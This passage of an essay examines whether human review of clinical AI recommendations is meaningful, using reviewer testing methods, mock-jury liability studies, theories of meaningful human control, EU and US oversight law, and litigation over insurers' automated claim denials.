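Planted test cases would show the difference. With 50 wrong outputs planted in each ward, Ward A's reviewers would catch about 40 and Ward B's five or six. The hospital should use mistakes the system has actually made, since invented ones may be too easy to spot, and it must stop them from reaching a patient. It also needs to plant correct outputs, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Fifty cases are enough to assess a ward but not each person on it, because a reviewer who catches five out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

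A hospital can tell whether review adds accuracy by looking at the outcomes of overrides, which include both the errors reviewers corrected and the errors they introduced. To find out how many errors reviewers missed, it must also check a sample of the recommendations they accepted. Outcomes can be hard to interpret. If a doctor rejects a recommended dose and the patient recovers on a different one, nobody knows how the patient would have done on the machine's dose. Independent experts can compare the two doses without knowing which came from the machine, though they may share the doctor's assumptions.

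The time spent on each case can show that a doctor did not review it. If opening and reading a record takes at least a minute, an approval after six seconds was not based on the record. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the doctor did review the case, since they may have been interrupted.

Regular practice without the machine shows what reviewers can still do alone, and may help them keep their skills. Past cases with known answers are better for this than live patients, who would lose the machine's help. Ten cases a month at six minutes each would take an hour, and a doctor could learn straight away which ones she got wrong. None of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance, only one followed them over time, and only two took place in real clinical settings. A hospital will therefore have to gather much of the evidence from its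 own staff.

### When no outcome can settle the decision

In the case of the woman on the ventilator, a hospital can use these checks to test whether reviewers notice a factual error, such as a wrong age, but not whether they weigh survival against burden correctly. The working arrangements therefore have to allow people to challenge the decision.

The simplest start is for the doctor and the daughter each to write down, before either sees any output, what they think should happen, why, and what would change their minds. Leivaditis and colleagues want clinicians to document their reasons whenever the final decision differs materially from the machine's recommendation. On a contested decision, the doctor should also have to explain agreement, since a rule that covers only departures makes it easier to follow the machine. The reason would have to be one the daughter can dispute, such as "She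 told her sister that she dreaded dependence", so "The system advised it" would not count.

Written reasons also let a hospital check its decisions for consistency. Suppose doctors stop treatment for 60 of 100 patients when the unit is full and for 40 of 100 similar patients when beds are free. Something other than the patients' interests is probably influencing the decisions, and the hospital can see this without knowing the right number.

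A second doctor is less useful here than on a question of diagnosis, because both doctors may weigh survival against burden in the same way. The daughter and other relatives can tell the doctors how the patient lived and what she said. Leivaditis and colleagues hold that authority over the patient's values remains with the patient and can't pass to clinicians or machines, though their framework for such decisions has not yet been tested clinically.

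An ethics committee can check whether the facts are right, whether the account of the patient's values is fair, and whether the doctor has a conflict of interest. Its members should hear the daughter and the doctor before they see any recommendation from the system. They should receive the survival estimate as information, not as an instruction. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI more often when it gave instructions than when it described the situation neutrally. If the hospital appoints all the committee's members, the daughter may reasonably doubt their independence.

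A time-limited trial of treatment can sometimes resolve the disagreement. The doctor and the daughter would agree to continue ventilation for two weeks, and decide in advance which signs to look for and what each result will mean. Suppose that 75 per cent of patients who will survive can follow a simple command by then, compared with 10 per cent of those who won't. If a patient starts with a 40 per cent chance of survival, that chance rises to about 83 per cent if they follow the command and falls to about 16 per cent if they don't. The daughter would continue treatment if the chance of survival were above 20 per cent, and the doctor if it were above 67 per cent. If they still weigh survival against burden as they did before, they will agree whatever the result.

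A weaker sign would not do this. If only 60 per cent of survivors could follow a command by then, a patient who failed the test would still have a 23 per cent chance, and the daughter would want to go on. The trial also has drawbacks. The patient undergoes two more weeks of intensive care, and if she starts to breathe unaided without waking, there will no longer be a ventilator to withdraw. But stopping is irreversible, so when the disagreement is about uncertain prospects, a short trial with a fixed end is usually the better first step.

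If they still disagree at the end, the daughter needs a way to appeal, and so does a nurse or doctor who thinks treatment is wronging the patient. The appeal should go to people who took no part in the original decision and have the power to change it. Otherwise it is another pseudo-option. Running the same model again on the same record doesn't count as an appeal, since the model will probably repeat its recommendation. Treatment should continue until the appeal is over, and the appeal should have a deadline short enough that delay does not decide the matter. The people who hear it need the written reasons, the system's inputs and the record of what happened during the trial, so that they can check whether the doctor relied on a mistaken fact, ignored evidence of what the patient wanted, or put the hospital's interests before hers.

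## Who answers for the decision: law, liability and nominal review

Malpractice law usually treats negligence as a departure from customary care, and the use of AI is not yet customary. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that, for now, a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one. The review also cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

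Fear of blame can make a doctor defer to a system without trusting it. One London GP interviewed for *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* had used C the Signs, a program that estimates a patient's risk of various cancers. The GP thought at first that the program had reduced their responsibility, then realised that "we've still got a responsibility to act on what they've told me". The GP found the percentages unhelpful but wondered whether every suggested test was now obligatory.

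### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Few malpractice cases reach a public verdict, so most of the evidence comes from mock juries. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case involving a missed brain bleed, participants sided with the patient 56 per cent of the time when the case did not mention AI, half the time when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found it.

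When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. A hospital that has measured its system's error rate can therefore use the figure to defend its doctors as well as to guide them.

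An invented example shows the incentive this creates. An AI flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and 20 of them contain a bleed. If she dismissed every flag and every missed bleed reached a jury like this one, she would lose about 15 cases, compared with 11 without the AI. She could avoid all 15 by ordering another test for everyone flagged, but 980 people would have a test they did not need. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the study, makes the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

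The Penn State article describes a second experiment by the same group, published in March 2026, with 282 participants and the same missed bleed. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other she read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty when she read the scan once, and 53 per cent when she read it twice. The experiment can't separate the effect of a second reading from the effect of forming an independent view first.

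It also can't show that a second reading protects patients, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. A hospital could cut its legal risk with an extra reading that never finds anything. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer and that each practice will have to weigh the extra time against the liability.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) compared the two kinds of mistake directly in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system, in routine use at the hospital, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether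 a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German adults and German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, not a jury. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, to show how agreeing with the AI affected them.

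| Participants | Standard dose, AI advised it | Standard dose, AI advised against it | Non-standard dose, AI advised it | Non-standard dose, AI advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

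(The article prints the German physicians' third figure as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

Agreement with the AI raised the rating in every group, whichever dose the physician gave. Among Americans in 2020, it added 1.22 points for either dose. By 2023 it added 0.42, so the legal advantage of following the AI may be shrinking, although the two samples came from different survey panels. In the newer study, the largest difference was among the German physicians, who rated the non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it.

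In the versions where the physician accepted the advice, it turned out to be wrong for the patient, so participants were more forgiving of a doctor who followed wrong advice than of one who rejected right advice. Some lawyers had expected the opposite. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes an article advising that the safest way to use medical AI was to confirm decisions the doctor would have made anyway, since the law protects standard care. A doctor who used AI only in this way would not benefit from it when its recommendation was better than the doctor's own decision.

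These participants did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, and they rated reasonableness rather than reaching verdicts. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm. If she is confident that following the advice will injure the patient, rejecting it may be both right and legally safer.

The standard of care could also change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports the emerging argument that once a type of tool becomes accurate and widespread, a physician who does not use it could be negligent. Physicians who overrode the tool would then need a stronger justification than they do now, even if they had become no worse at judging when to override it.

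### Operators who take the blame

Blame does not always fall on the person who had the most control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb moral and legal responsibility for a failure she could do little to prevent, though this protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

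Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Less attention went to the managers, who had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and to the designers, whose control room misled the operators. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects to accounts that blame only them.

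The Belgian physicians interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues described a similar position. They said that responsibility ultimately stayed with them, although they controlled neither the design of an AI system nor how it worked. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38 per cent of the junior doctors thought the clinician alone would be responsible if care involving AI went wrong, and none thought the developer alone would be. Patients spread the blame more widely. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76 per cent of those surveyed would hold the hospital accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70 per cent the radiologist and 55 per cent the developer.

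According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, two experiments published in 2026 (with 299 and 602 participants) also suggest that people are more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when an injury involves AI than when it involves only a human physician. The reaction was weaker when the physician had reviewed and interpreted the AI's output than when the physician had simply relied on it.

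That finding counts against the idea that the nearest human always gets the blame. But if a physician's visible involvement reduces complaints, hospitals have an incentive to show that a physician was involved, whether or not she had the time or information to change the decision. The mock-jury result on second readings gives them the same incentive.

Sometimes the reviewer does deserve the blame. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise human judgement, and that they can breach that duty by deferring to a machine despite contrary evidence they have seen. A doctor who had the allergy record in front of her and ten minutes to spare can't excuse herself by blaming a badly designed program, though she would have a much better defence if the hospital had given her only 30 seconds.

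### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to specify how much control a person needs before it is fair to hold her responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take their title phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and able to press a button but lack the information or options to affect what matters. Even someone who affects the outcome may lack control if she can't respond properly under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can do.

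They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

In the ventilator case, a system would fail to track reasons if its recommendation did not change after someone entered the patient's signed wish to continue treatment. Tracing would fail if the developer chose the survival threshold without telling the hospital, the hospital bought the system without asking, and the doctor signed without knowing that a threshold existed. Having her name on the form would not fix this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control unfair and difficult to enforce in court.

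Their account does not require a human to approve each decision. They argue that highly autonomous systems should remain under human control, and can do so if people set the limits well beforehand and can answer for them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who apply the idea to medicine, are stricter. They want the clinician's judgement to come first in every case, and require that decisions be traceable and that patients know about the AI.

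In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the theory so that designers can apply it. Contested decisions also raise the question of whose reasons the system should track. A system that followed the hospital's reasons perfectly could be under meaningful human control and still ignore the daughter's. The two conditions help identify who should answer for a decision, but they don't settle who should have made it.

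### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required. The experiments on accepting wrong advice support this finding. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any doubt about an algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it. The agency and the vendor keep the benefits of the system while a front-line worker takes responsibility for its mistakes.

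Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one, and then produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could examine both the justification and the evidence before the system went into use. If human reviewers did not catch errors, the agency could not rely on them as a safeguard.

One reply is that review has other uses, such as giving patients someone who will hear their objections. Green's argument is compatible with this, provided nobody presents review as protection against error. A more practical reply is that removing a weak requirement might leave patients with no safeguard, since hospitals and insurers would probably keep using the software. An insurer's promise of review by a doctor also gives patients something to sue over if the review never happens, although this helps them only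 after the harm.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Legislators have mostly relied on the kind of requirement that Green criticises. The table sets out five rules from Europe and the United States.

| Rule | What it asks of the reviewer | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | To understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and be able to disregard, override or stop the system | The share of errors that reviewers catch |
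| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | To take a real part in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies | How often that part changes a decision |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support | Nothing directly, but software may escape regulation as a medical device if a professional can independently review the basis for its advice | Whether professionals do review it |
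| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | To decide medical necessity personally, considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation | The time spent and the share of denials that are wrong |
| Arizona's law on insurance denials | To review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement | How often that judgement departs from the insurer's software |

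Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and most of the duty falls on the developer, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But people who are aware of automation bias can still be swayed by it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken 20 hours of training in AI and still did much worse when its advice was flawed.

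These duties do not yet apply in hospitals. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law, and tighter limits on the use of health data. If a signature were enough to make a decision no longer "solely" automated, any organisation could easily avoid the article. European data-protection authorities have therefore advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

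The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A hospital whose doctors almost always follow a system's recommendation might face the same argument, although a court would have to decide whether the reasoning applies to medical treatment.

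In guidance most recently revised in January 2026, the FDA interprets a statute that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a device. Software can qualify if it is designed to let a doctor check its reasoning, even if every doctor who uses it clicks "accept" without checking. The FDA does recognise that a doctor making an urgent decision may have no time to check. The exemption covers only software that advises health professionals, so a program that made recommendations directly to the daughter would not qualify.

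The state insurance laws are the most specific about who decides. California's, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a licensed clinician competent in the issue. Arizona's, in force since July 2026, adds that an insurer's medical director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. To enforce that rule, a regulator would need to know what the director read and for how long, which a signature on a denial does not show.

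### Insurance denials

Litigation against two large American insurers shows what can go wrong when a doctor's review is mainly nominal. In 2023 the newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx, a Cigna program that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. When the two did not match, a doctor signed the denial. According to company records obtained by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

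Reviewing all 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each would take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could add nothing to the program's answer and had no chance of noticing if its list was wrong.

Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx is a simple tool for checking codes and does not use AI. It also said that the tool applies to common, low-cost procedures and that the check takes place after treatment. Patients sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had denied claims without the doctor's review their plans promised. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to continue.

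UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company used these estimates to override treating doctors and end payment early, and that it disciplined employees who strayed from the predicted length of stay. Any real review depends on the freedom to disagree, which these employees lacked if the allegation is true. UnitedHealth denied that the program makes coverage decisions, saying that it serves as a guide and that doctors decide under Medicare's rules.

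In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the patients pursue breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to the insurance documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In this ruling and the one in the Cigna case, the courts decided only which claims could go forward, not whether the allegations were true.

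The best-known allegation in the UnitedHealth complaint is that nH Predict had an error rate of over 90 per cent, because patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten. The plaintiffs also alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, so 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and their outcomes would be almost no evidence about the other 998 denials. Patients with the clearest cases may also be the most likely to appeal. The successful appeals do suggest that UnitedHealth's first review let through some denials it could not defend, but finding out how many would require auditing a random sample.

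### Dropping the review of each case

Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals openly allows renewals that no doctor reviews. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and Doctronic's program then handles the rest alone, except in uncertain cases. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering the program's decisions, so a harmed patient has an identifiable company to pursue and doctors are not blamed for renewals they never saw.

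In some respects this arrangement gives people more control than the one alleged at Cigna. The people who set the limits can answer for them, and doctors who review 250 cases properly will learn more about the program than doctors who sign 300,000 without reading them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions could in principle allow the arrangement, but those of Omeljančiuk and colleagues rule it out because no clinician exercises judgement in the ordinary case.

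The initial review is still a limited safeguard. If the program wrongly renewed 1 per cent of prescriptions in a class, the first 250 would have about an 8 per cent chance of containing no errors. The same rate would produce 1,000 mistakes across 100,000 renewals. The 250 patients may also differ from later ones, and the software may change. Handing over uncertain cases won't help when a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, because the program has no information that would mark the case as uncertain. Regular checks on a random sample of completed renewals would catch some of these errors, as would following up patients who later needed hospital care. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted, and the results of such checks would strengthen or weaken its case.

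Those checks are possible because doctors reviewing the record can usually agree that a renewal was a mistake. The same design would not work for a program that decided when to stop ventilation, because agreement among the reviewing doctors would not show that the program had weighed survival against burden correctly.
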